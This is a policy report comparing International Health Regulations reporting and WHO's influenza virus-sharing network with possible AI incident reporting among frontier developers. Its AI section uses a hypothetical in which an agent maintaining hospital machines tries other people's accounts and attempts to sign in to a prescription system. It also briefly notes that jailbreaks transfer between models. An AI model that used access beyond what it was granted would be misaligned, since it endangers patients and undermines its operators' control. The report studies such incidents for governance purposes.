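# Disease Surveillance as a Model for AI Incident Reporting Across Developers

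## Why compare AI incident reporting with disease surveillance?

Disease surveillance is the routine collection and analysis of information about illness, which health authorities use to decide when and where to act. AI incident reporting is a much younger practice, in which companies, users or researchers report to a regulator, a public database or one another that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which are binding rules for passing warnings between countries, require a state to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about certain events within a day of assessing them. The comparison raises the question of whether the companies that build the most capable AI models should have a similar duty to report to one another and to a neutral body.

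### Surveillance in public health

Disease surveillance officers often have to act before they have a diagnosis. WHO guidance on research methods for health emergencies describes syndromic surveillance, in which staff group symptoms, complaints and provisional diagnoses before anyone has confirmed a cause. The data are often ready the next day. If calls about fever and cough double in one district within a week, officials can send investigators and warn hospitals while laboratories are still trying to identify the pathogen.

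Disease surveillance also draws on less orderly information. In 2004, after the SARS outbreak, WHO's Western Pacific office set up what it called rumour surveillance, now known as event-based surveillance. Its staff read press releases, emails from country offices and reports from aid agencies as well as official notifications. Much of this information may turn out to be nothing, so the people who run such systems separate raw reports from confirmed ones. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, a study of a system that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Ethiopia, gives definitions based on WHO's. A signal is reported information, including rumours, that may point to an acute health risk, and it counts as an event only after someone has verified it. This distinction lets people report early without having to vouch for what they report.

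Disease surveillance crosses borders because the place where the first cases appear is rarely the only place at risk. A traveller can board a plane before feeling ill, and the country of arrival has more time to prepare if the country of departure has already reported the outbreak. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* lists growing travel, trade and movement of people, along with chemical and nuclear accidents, among the changes behind the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR). The revised rules took effect in June 2007 and bind 196 states. WHO's amended text has been current since 19 September 2025. Detection still happens locally. In WHO Foundation's *Behind the Scenes at WHO*, a staff member explains that WHO checks a worrying signal through its official networks or the IHR channel, then shares what it knows with governments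 on a restricted site and with the public through a bulletin.

### Frontier developers, incidents and near misses

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out tasks in many fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of these models from March 2025 by eight companies, five American and three Chinese. Newer models have since replaced these, but the split between countries matters more because no single government has full authority over all eight companies.

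A hypothetical case shows how hazards, near misses and incidents differ. Suppose a developer supplies an agent, meaning a model that takes many steps on a computer with little supervision, to maintain a hospital's machines. In testing, the developer's staff notice that the agent sometimes tries other people's accounts when a task stalls. This is a hazard, because nothing has gone wrong yet but something plausibly could. A month later, at the hospital, the agent tries to sign in to the prescription system and fails only because the account expired the day before. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the account had still worked, the sign-in would have been an incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or gains access or control that nobody intended it to have. It would count as an incident under this definition even if the agent changed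 no prescriptions.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions of an AI incident and found that most of those written for policy, including the one in the EU's AI Act, require harm to have already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events where harm nearly happened. Under a purely harm-based rule, the failed sign-in at the hospital would go unreported, even though it could warn the developer and its competitors of a problem before it harmed anyone. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

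### Where the first signs appear

Much of the information about such events starts with the developer. It trains and tests the model, and its own staff may use the model for research and engineering well before any customer does. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a closed meeting of 36 experts held in London in December 2025 by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, states that dangerous behaviour often first appears during this internal use. After release, the developer's software screens users' requests and the model's answers, both at the time and later in stored logs. The hospital in the example would see what happened on its own machines, but not whether the same agent had done the same thing at forty other customers.

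The developer's view is partial too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a developer can observe the first event but not its consequences. The developer may find that a model has helped someone with a weapon, or that an intruder has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but never learn what followed because the harm happens elsewhere. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) mentions state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence work and journalism. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though some of those people may have worked for the provider. The claim that the first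 signs are found inside one company is therefore stronger for failures in training, testing and internal use than for misuse by outsiders.

The company then largely decides for itself what to do with the information, unless a law requires otherwise. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked the US Congress whether a lab that discovered a dangerous new capability in its model would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release.

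A developer's silence about a failure matters more if other developers' models can fail in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues argue that models from different developers may share weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Researchers have shown that jailbreaks written for one model can work on many others. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to a virus crossing a border, and it is why a warning would be useful to a competitor. But jailbreaks are attacks from outside. It is less clear whether a bad tendency that emerges in one company's training will also emerge in another's. That presumably depends on how similar their training methods are.

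### What corresponds to what

The table compares the parts of the two systems. It includes influenza because WHO also coordinates a network of laboratories that share flu viruses year-round, and other laboratories can learn far more from a shared virus than from a message that people are ill.

| Disease surveillance | AI incident reporting | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| State | Frontier developer | Loose. A state is sovereign and a firm is not. Rival firms can also gain from each other's trouble. |
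| National focal point, the office that sends and receives IHR messages | Company reporting office | Close. Each gives the outside world one known address for warnings in both directions. |
| WHO | Receiving body, which takes in reports, checks them and decides what to pass on | Loose for now. WHO works under rules that bind 196 states, while AI reporting duties differ from one jurisdiction to the next. |
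| Virus sample | Agent transcript (the record of what an agent did) or a test that reproduces the behaviour | Loose for a transcript, closer for a test. |
| Pathogen | Failure of an AI model | Loose. The pathogen is not the reporter's own product. |

The difference that favours AI reporting is that the duty would fall on companies rather than sovereign states. WHO cannot force a health ministry to report, but a legislature can fine a company, demand its records and protect employees who speak up. A reporting duty for developers could therefore have firmer backing than the IHR have ever had. This advantage applies only within a single jurisdiction, however. A duty that covered both American and Chinese developers would need agreement between their governments, and that agreement would be subject to the same enforcement problem as the IHR.

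Competition discourages AI companies from sharing incident reports. A serious failure at one company may send customers to its rivals, and a detailed warning could also show those rivals something about how the company builds its models. States have their own reasons to keep outbreaks quiet, but they do not usually compete for patients, and an outbreak in one country is bad for the whole region.

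A government that reports cholera usually did not cause the outbreak, but a developer that reports a failure is describing a defect in something it built and sells, and a claimant's lawyer may later read that description. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers a closer parallel from the life sciences. In the United States, laboratories must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours after an organism escapes containment and must supply a narrative with a timeline. Like developers, these laboratories are responsible for what they report. Because the developer made the model, it can also alter or withdraw it, which no health ministry can do with a virus.

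A transcript of an AI incident is less useful to other developers than a flu virus sample is to other laboratories. A laboratory that receives a virus sample can grow the virus, study it and compare it with others. A developer that receives a competitor's transcript has the record of one episode involving a model it cannot examine, and the record may contain a customer's private data. A test would be more useful to share, if the developer that recorded the episode can turn it into a task that any model can attempt. Competitors could then run the test themselves to find out whether their models behave the same way.

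An outbreak in one country can cause an outbreak in the next because people infect one another, but an AI failure at one company does not normally cause the same failure at another. If the failure recurs, it is because the two models have something in common. A warning therefore gives other developers more time to respond only if their models share the cause, and nobody can know in advance whether they do.

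### Who has drawn on public health

Some researchers have applied public health methods for interpreting unreliable data to AI incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that AI systems resemble pathogens in that the size of the exposed population is unknown, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy. A rise in reported incidents may reflect more dangerous systems, wider use, or simply more press coverage. To address the same problem, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose that expert panels assign each type of incident to a phase, much as health agencies classified the stages of COVID-19 when case counts were unreliable. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) looks for precursors of harm in the outputs of deployed models, whereas incident databases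 list harms after the fact.

These methods are useful, but where they rely on public databases, they can only use incidents that have already become public, and that takes time. The mean reporting delay was 170 days for the 75 self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database. A warning that late will not help many people prevent the next case. Statistical corrections also cannot recover an event that a company never disclosed.

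The IHR also provide a model for a duty to notify, with a short list of diseases that a state must always report, however few the cases. Gomez and colleagues, working with The Future Society, apply this idea to a handful of AI events where waiting for proof of harm would mean waiting too long. The World Internet Conference, an international body whose AI safety programme has leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, made a more general comparison in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). The paper describes WHO's rules as a valuable reference for sharing information and giving early warning about AI, but adds that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing institution. The Future Society more modestly suggests that health agencies add standard AI codes to their existing surveillance forms.

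These sources provide less independent support than the list of names suggests, because the papers by Gomez, Abraham and Mengesha all came out of one research programme, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and those by Abraham and Mengesha share three authors. The escalation work is also mainly about when governments should coordinate across borders. It counts a near miss relevant to other developers as grounds for an alert, but it does not settle whether one developer should be obliged to warn another.

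A duty to report directly affects only the notification delay, the time between someone noticing a failure and telling those who need to know. It can only indirectly shorten the time before anyone notices the failure, when a warning from one developer prompts others to look for the same fault in their own models. It could also lengthen that time if firms that fear the consequences of a report decide to look less hard.

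## What must a country report under the International Health Regulations, and when?

A country must notify WHO of any event on its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern, within a day of assessing the event. Only WHO's Director-General can declare such an emergency, which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Countries have to report before anyone knows whether an event will become such an emergency, so the IHR include a flowchart, called the decision instrument, that officials use to work out which events to report.

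### From a list of diseases to any dangerous event

The earlier rules required governments to notify WHO only of diseases on a list. WHO's member states adopted the International Sanitary Regulations in 1951 to replace a collection of separate quarantine treaties, and renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969. The list at first had six diseases, but after amendments in 1973 and 1981, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. A government had to report even a few cases of cholera but not an outbreak of an unlisted disease that was killing hundreds of people.

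Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002 and reached more than two dozen countries in 2003. It was a new disease, so no list of reportable diseases could have included it, and China had no duty under the IHR to report it.

The 2005 revision replaced the list with broad definitions. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text, which defines a disease as any illness or medical condition, whatever its origin, that could significantly harm people. An event is a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. A chemical leak or a contaminated food shipment can therefore be notifiable before anyone falls ill. If an event falls within the field of another international body, as a radiation accident would, WHO must alert that body immediately.

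The broader rule is harder to apply. A laboratory test can show whether a patient has cholera, but officials have to judge whether an event "may" become an international emergency. Those officials work for the government that could lose trade and tourism if it reports the event.

### How much time passes before the clock starts

An invented outbreak shows how the deadlines work. On day 1, a market trader in a provincial town falls ill with severe pneumonia. By day 10, the town's hospital has admitted nine people with the same symptoms. Two would be normal for the season. One patient has died, and two are nurses who treated the first patients. Tests for influenza and the common bacterial causes are negative, and nobody has yet established where the patients had travelled.

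Annex 1 of the IHR describes what each level of a health system should be able to do. Local staff should notice disease or death above the expected level for the place and time of year, and immediately report what they know about symptoms, test results, cases and deaths. Officials at the next level up, such as the province, should confirm the report and send it to the national government if it is urgent. An event is urgent if its impact is serious, or if it is unusual and has a high potential to spread. The health ministry should be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours.

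Suppose the hospital reports to the province on day 10 and the province reports to the ministry on day 11. If the ministry uses its full 48 hours, it finishes the assessment on day 13, and the 24-hour limit in Article 6 begins only then. WHO may first hear of the outbreak on day 14, almost two weeks after the trader fell ill, even though the government missed no deadline.

The IHR set no deadline for detecting a particular outbreak, so none applies to the time before the hospital noticed the pattern. Article 5 does require each state to build the capacity to detect, assess and report events within five years of the date the IHR take effect for it. A state can obtain a two-year extension and, in exceptional circumstances, up to two years more.

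Under the IHR, a ministry should be capable of assessing an event within 48 hours, but this does not set a separate time limit for each case. The IHR also do not define when an assessment ends, which is probably the easiest gap in the reporting duty to exploit. A ministry that wants to delay can keep the assessment open until one more laboratory result arrives, and the 24 hours for notifying WHO do not start until the assessment is finished.

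Once the ministry decides to notify WHO, it does so through the national focal point, which must be reachable at all times and communicates with a matching contact point at WHO. The focal point also gathers information from clinics, ports and other government departments, and passes information back to them.

### The decision instrument

The decision instrument in Annex 2 sorts events into three groups. A state must always notify WHO of even a single case of any of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild-type virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Officials need not judge how serious the case is, because the IHR treat any case of these diseases as unusual and potentially serious. Gomez and colleagues adapt this short list for AI.

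The second group consists of diseases that officials must always assess but need not always report. It includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. It also covers diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. A few cholera cases in a country where cholera is common might not require notification, though the old rules would have required it.

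The third group is everything else of potential international concern, including events with an unknown cause. For the second and third groups, officials answer four questions, and the state must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. The annex breaks the four questions into eleven smaller ones, and a yes to any smaller question counts as a yes to the larger question it falls under. The table applies the questions to the invented outbreak while the ministry is assessing it.

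| Question | Grounds for answering yes | The invented outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Cases or deaths are high for the place, time or population; the event could have a high impact; or the country needs outside help. | Yes. The hospital has nine cases where it would expect two, and health workers are among the sick. |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause is unknown, the illness is more severe than expected, or the disease is new to the country or had disappeared from it. | Yes. Tests have ruled out the common causes. |
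| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | There is a link to similar events abroad, or something suggests that the disease could cross a border. | Unknown. Nobody has traced the patients' travel. |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events led to restrictions before; the suspected source is a traded product; the event coincides with an international gathering or heavy tourism; or foreign officials or journalists are asking about it. | Probably. Other countries restricted travel after earlier outbreaks of unexplained pneumonia. |

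The ministry has to notify WHO even though it does not know what the pathogen is, where it came from or whether it has left the country, because its answers to the first two questions are enough. The instrument is well designed in this respect. Officials can meet the threshold with facts that a provincial hospital would have, and they may not need to answer the questions that take longest.

The result would have been less clear on day 5, when the hospital had three patients and no test results. Three cases were barely above normal, and the cause was unknown only because the laboratory had not finished testing. Without the test results, officials also could not tell whether the event resembled earlier outbreaks that led to travel restrictions. The flowchart has no "don't know" option, and an official who treats each unknown as a no will reach the box that reads "Not notified at this stage.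 Reassess when more information becomes available."

Under Article 8, a state that has too little information to complete the decision instrument should still keep WHO informed through its focal point and consult WHO about what to do. It can also ask WHO to help assess the evidence. The government in the example could have told WHO on day 5 that it had three unexplained cases and was waiting for tests. WHO would have had to keep this as confidential as a formal notification.

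Outside attention can also make an event notifiable. Suppose the tests on the three patients come back negative on day 6, which makes the event unusual, and a foreign journalist then calls the ministry about it. A request for information from international media is one of the grounds for answering yes to the fourth question. The ministry now has two yes answers and must notify, even though the outbreak is no bigger than it was the day before. This rule makes some sense, because rumours can lead other countries to impose restrictions whether or not the disease is dangerous. It also means that a government gains little by keeping quiet about an event that foreigners already know about.

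### What WHO does with a report

After notifying WHO of an event, a government must keep sending the details it has under Article 6(2), such as laboratory results, the number of cases and deaths, the conditions that affect the spread and the measures it has taken. When necessary, it must also report difficulties and the support it needs. Article 7 requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event, "irrespective of origin or source", that might become an international emergency to give WHO all relevant public health information. This includes laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, which a government might be especially reluctant to discuss.

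Article 9 lets WHO use reports from sources other than the government concerned, including the press. Canada's public health agency runs a tool, which it developed with WHO, that filters media reports from around the world, according to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional organisation for the Americas. Before WHO acts on such a report, it must consult the country concerned and try to have the report verified. It must also make the information available to states. It can keep the source confidential only where there is good reason to, so a doctor who bypasses the ministry and writes to WHO has no guarantee of anonymity.

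Other governments can report too. Suppose that on day 12 a hospital across the border admits a lorry driver who had visited the market. The neighbouring state must inform WHO, as far as practicable, within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk outside its territory that may spread disease internationally. The evidence must be an imported or exported human case, contaminated goods, or a carrier such as an infected mosquito. The first country's 24 hours start only when it finishes its own assessment, so the neighbour could have to report first, on day 13. The neighbour also has less reason to hide an outbreak that began elsewhere.

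WHO would then ask the first country to verify the report. Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and to provide whatever public health information is available. The 24 hours start when WHO sends its request, so the government cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its assessment, though it can still send a reply that contains little information. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*, gives WHO's own figures for 2025. WHO assessed 472 events with possible international implications and substantiated 396 of them. It sent 255 verification requests, and states answered 61% of them within 24 hours.

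WHO must also offer to work with the country to assess the risk of international spread and whether control measures are adequate. This can include supporting an on-site assessment. If the country declines and the risk is large enough to justify it, WHO should share what it knows with other states while still urging the country to accept. WHO must consider the country's views but does not need its permission to share the information.

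Article 11 limits what WHO may pass on. WHO must send other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But it needs the reporting country's agreement to make what it learns from a notification, a consultation or a neighbour's report generally available to them. It does not need that agreement if the Director-General has declared an international emergency, WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, control measures are unlikely to work, the country lacks the capacity to stop the spread, or the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international controls. In every case, WHO must first consult the country where the event is happening.

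WHO faces stricter conditions for telling the public than for telling states. It may publish information from these confidential channels only after releasing it to states, and only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. According to Ramakrishnan, WHO used its secure website for focal points in 2025 to post updates on 88 new and ongoing events involving 33 states.

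These limits help persuade governments to report. A ministry that calls WHO about three unexplained cases can expect that the call will not be in the news the next morning. But a neighbouring country may not learn of a risk while WHO and the first government are still discussing it. Article 11 does not list press reports that WHO finds itself among its confidential channels, so a government that volunteers information seems to keep more control over it than one that waits for a newspaper to publish the story.

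### Declaring an emergency

The duty to notify is separate from the decision to declare an international emergency, and most notified events are never declared emergencies. Under Article 12, the Director-General makes that decision after weighing information from the affected country, the decision instrument, the scientific evidence, the advice of the Emergency Committee (a panel of outside experts), and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic.

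By day 20 in the invented case, hospitals in two neighbouring countries have patients with the same pneumonia. The Director-General thinks this is an international emergency and consults the governments concerned. If they agree, the Emergency Committee advises on what countries should do. If the first country objects and they cannot agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to the committee anyway. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. The first country can present its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed to prepare. The Director-General makes the final decision, and the country cannot veto it.

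A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers or inspecting cargo. The IHR define these recommendations as non-binding advice. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

### The 2024 amendments

Governments adopted a large set of amendments on 1 June 2024, after the experience of COVID-19 and a difficult negotiation in Geneva. They took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The best-known change is a new level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. To declare one, the Director-General must first find that an international emergency exists and that a communicable disease is causing it. The disease must also meet four conditions:

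- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Since high risk is enough for the first three conditions, the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic has fully developed.

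The case for the new level rests on how governments responded to COVID-19 in early 2020. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, but Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* argues that many governments acted only after WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March. The new level gives that word a legal meaning under the IHR, which it lacked at the time. It adds little else within the IHR, because the provisions on recommendations and access to medical products apply to any international emergency. Its value depends on whether governments respond faster to the stronger name. It does not change what a country must report, since the decision instrument still refers only to the ordinary level of emergency.

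The amendments that affect reporting are smaller. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the old and new wording together. Article 8 previously provided that a state with too little information to complete the decision instrument "may" keep WHO advised, and Article 10 that WHO "may" share information about a serious risk when a country declines its help. Both articles now use "should". This makes silence harder to justify but does not create a firm obligation, for which the IHR use "shall". The 24-hour rule in Article 6 did not change. Each state must now have a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the IHR, in addition to a focal point.

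The decision instrument also now mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which affects cases like the invented outbreak. Officials must put such a cluster through the four questions, but they still have to notify only if at least two answers are yes. Scoop slightly overstates the change when it welcomes it as an obligation to report these clusters. The difference may be small in practice, because a severe cluster with no known cause will usually count as unusual and often as serious.

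WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and any government that did nothing for ten months accepted them without having to ratify them. South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, contrasts this with WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement, which states must ratify before it can take effect. To reject an amendment, a state only has to write to the Director-General before the deadline. It can also accept an amendment with reservations. Four states that had rejected an earlier change shortening the periods for rejection and entry into force had until March 2026 to decide, and the amendments were due to take effect for them in September 2026.

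By Ramakrishnan's count, eleven of the 196 states bound by the IHR rejected the amendments and two made reservations. One of the eleven was the United States, which sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), which carried a Reuters report. The US government objected that the amendments expanded WHO's role and that the public had too little say in them.

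South Centre says that the other states that rejected the amendments acted mainly to assert national sovereignty over health security, and it considers their decision misguided. The sovereignty argument looks weak on reporting, because the amendments leave the main reporting duty unchanged and Article 3 still recognises each state's right to make its own health laws. The argument is stronger against the new Article 10, which encourages WHO to share information about a country that has refused its help.

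A state that rejects the amendments must still report under the earlier text, including its 24-hour rule. The US position is more complicated because President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and the IHR contain no rule on what happens to the obligations of a member that leaves the organisation. US opposition has also extended beyond the IHR. According to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026), the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed a United Nations declaration on pandemics in October 2026 that 153 countries supported, amid disputes over access to vaccines.

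### What WHO cannot do

WHO cannot force a government to report. If the ministry in the example decides on day 13 to say nothing, it breaks Article 6, but WHO has no power to fine it, suspend its rights under the IHR or order it to hand over hospital records. WHO can ask the government for verification, which the government then has a duty to provide, but it can break that duty too.

WHO also cannot send investigators into a country without the government's consent. It can offer a team, and if the government refuses, it can tell other states about the risk. Without access, WHO has to rely on what it can learn from outside the country at the stage when evidence from the first patients would be most useful.

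Other states have little more power over a government that conceals an outbreak. Under Article 56, they should first try to settle a dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, and they can agree to refer it to the Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have accepted it in advance. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all states party to the IHR to help them carry out the rules, but Article 54 bis describes its work as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". The committee was due to first meet from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the campaign group Third World Network, note that its draft terms of reference rely on collaboration and peer learning. They object that the draft gives the committee no explicit role in overseeing WHO.

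WHO does have the power to expose a problem. It can pass information to other governments over a country's objection and declare an emergency on its territory without its agreement. This can be a serious threat to a country that depends on trade and tourism, but it is less effective against a government that believes WHO will not find out.

WHO also cannot protect a country that reports promptly against other states' travel and trade restrictions. Under Article 43, states may impose health measures stricter than those WHO recommends if the measures have scientific grounds and restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. A state that turns away travellers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the affected country can request consultations, but neither can make it reopen the border. The government in the example could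 notify WHO on day 14, as the IHR require, and have its exports held at other countries' borders on day 15.

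## How does the global influenza network share viruses across borders?

The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) is a network of laboratories that collect, study and exchange flu viruses all year round. WHO founded it in 1952 and still coordinates it. GISRS laboratories ship viruses every season, mostly from ordinary cases of flu, whereas governments report to WHO under the IHR when something unusual happens. The laboratories need ordinary viruses because flu changes constantly, and scientists can recognise an unusual virus only if they know what the usual ones look like.

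GISRS also began without any legal duty to share viruses. Fidler (2008) notes in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that no treaty governed the network, so laboratories sent viruses abroad by custom. The custom held for about half a century, until Indonesia's government objected to how companies were using its viruses.

### From a swab to a vaccine

A clinic in Kenya, for example, might swab a feverish patient and send the sample to the country's National Influenza Centre, where staff test it for flu, identify the type of virus and add the result to FluNet, WHO's shared database of weekly counts. Staadegaard (2023), in *The impact of the SARS‐CoV‐2 pandemic on global influenza surveillance*, reports 146 such centres in 123 countries. Nivel, a Dutch health research institute, says the network covered more than 127 countries, areas or territories in 2022,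 up from 25 countries in 1952.

Most swabs stay at the national influenza centre. The centre ships some typical circulating viruses, along with any it cannot identify, to a WHO Collaborating Centre, which compares viruses from many countries. WHO lists seven Collaborating Centres, including one in Melbourne, and four Essential Regulatory Laboratories, which help to standardise vaccines.

The Collaborating Centre reads the virus's genes and tests whether antiviral drugs still work against it. To check the current vaccine, scientists often infect a ferret with the vaccine virus, because ferrets catch human flu, and collect its antibodies. They then dilute the antibodies step by step to find the point at which they no longer block each virus being tested. Suppose the antibodies block the vaccine virus at dilutions up to 1,280-fold, but block the Kenyan virus only up to 160-fold. Blocking the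 Kenyan virus then takes eight times as much antibody, so the vaccine may protect people poorly against it.

Experts from these laboratories meet each February to recommend viruses for the next northern winter's vaccine, and each September to do the same for the southern winter. If they choose the Kenyan virus, a laboratory turns it into a candidate vaccine virus, a version that manufacturers can grow safely and in bulk. Production takes about six months, so a virus that reaches the Collaborating Centre in March is usually too late for the following northern winter's vaccine.

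According to WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance & Response System*, laboratories tested about 3.5 million specimens in 2017 and sent 40,000 of them, roughly one in 90, from more than 110 countries to Collaborating Centres. The centres characterised about 10,000 viruses, and the network developed about 45 candidate vaccine viruses. But the network's coverage had large gaps. In 2019, only eight of the world's 17 influenza transmission zones (groups of countries with similar flu seasons) sent enough specimens before the vaccine meeting for scientists to detect new variants reliably.

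Because the influenza network runs all year, it is also ready when another disease appears. According to WHO, the National Influenza Centres became the main hubs for COVID-19 testing, and Nepal's centre was the country's first reference laboratory to test for the new virus, in January 2020.

### What a virus shows that a report cannot

A written case report can list how many people are ill, how old they are and how many have died. It can show whether existing antibodies stop the virus, whether the usual drugs work or whether a standard test would detect it only if the reporting laboratory has already done those experiments. A laboratory that has the virus can do them itself, and can keep the virus frozen to investigate questions years later that nobody thought to ask at the time.

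Shared viruses are also used to make vaccines. Within days of receiving the new pandemic virus in 2009, Collaborating Centres passed it to the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains, according to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*. Those laboratories needed a virus they could grow, which even a detailed case report could not have provided.

A genetic sequence falls between the two. Scientists can email it, check it for known drug-resistance mutations and rebuild the virus from it. But they cannot yet predict exactly how antibodies will respond from a sequence alone, so they still need a virus, either shipped or rebuilt, for the ferret test.

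### Indonesia's refusal

H5N1 is a bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. Hong (2018) reports in *Viral Sovereignty* that Indonesia had 116 human cases between July 2005 and December 2007, the most in the world, and that 81% were fatal. Scientists tracking H5N1 therefore needed Indonesian viruses more than any others.

Towards the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending flu viruses to WHO. According to Fidler, an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of viruses shared through the network without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia's government argued that poor countries were giving away viruses that companies in rich countries used to make vaccines poor countries could not afford. In Intellectual Property Watch's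 *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007), an Indonesian official complained of an "unfair mechanism". A WHO official told the same publication that flu vaccines had until then been a "north-north process", since industrialised countries were the main market.

The dispute continued after WHO and Indonesia issued a joint statement in February 2007 and after the United States and Japan, in March, offered six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile. On 23 May the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, passed a resolution that asked WHO to set up an H5N1 vaccine stockpile and propose fairer terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, after withholding its viruses for most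 of the year.

The two sides also disagreed about the law. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over its viruses under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that lets countries control access to their genetic resources. Fidler doubts that the treaty fits, because it was meant to protect plants and animals that a country had looked after, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of H5N1. The US delegation and WHO's Director-General replied that the revised IHR required countries to share viruses. But those rules took effect only in June 2007, and they require states to provide "public health information" but don't mention samples.

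Fidler sets out a case for reading the IHR as requiring governments to share viruses, and a case for reading them as requiring only information. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, take the second reading, which seems closer to the text. Under that reading, a government can refuse to send a virus and still comply with the IHR by sharing information about it.

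Indonesia's complaint about unequal access to vaccines was stronger than its argument from the biodiversity treaty. Its refusal to share viruses put everyone at risk, including its own citizens, but earlier requests for fairer access had achieved little. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* records that WHO's members had still not agreed on a new system when the H1N1 pandemic revived the dispute in 2009. Rich countries had already reserved much of the vaccine.

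### The 2011 framework

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011. Under it, countries are expected to send flu viruses with pandemic potential to GISRS quickly, and companies that benefit from the network contribute in return. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* excludes seasonal flu, so most of the viruses that GISRS handles fall outside these rules.

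The framework has two standard contracts. SMTA1 covers transfers between GISRS laboratories. Anyone outside the network who receives a virus must sign SMTA2 with WHO and promise benefits in return. WHO records each transfer in a public online system, and each shipment carries a notice of the duty to sign. Morich and colleagues explain that waiting for signed contracts could delay shipments, so WHO began allowing them while negotiations continued. In 2019, member states clarified when a company that uses a virus only indirectly must sign.

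WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 93 agreements. The counts in the table come from this list, and the examples of commitments come from Morich and colleagues.

| Recipient | Agreements | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines and antivirals | 15 | Many vaccine makers promise to donate 8% of their pandemic production and reserve 2% for WHO at affordable prices. |
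| Makers of other products | 2 | Commitments include 250,000 diagnostic kits and 25 million syringes. |
| Universities, research institutes and others | 76 | They need not give anything, but 29 have offered a contribution, mostly training. |

If a manufacturer with the usual terms produced 100 million doses in a pandemic, WHO would get 8 million free and could buy 2 million more. The percentages apply to production in real time, so WHO should receive doses as they leave the factory rather than after richer customers have theirs. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, it has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production and up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs.

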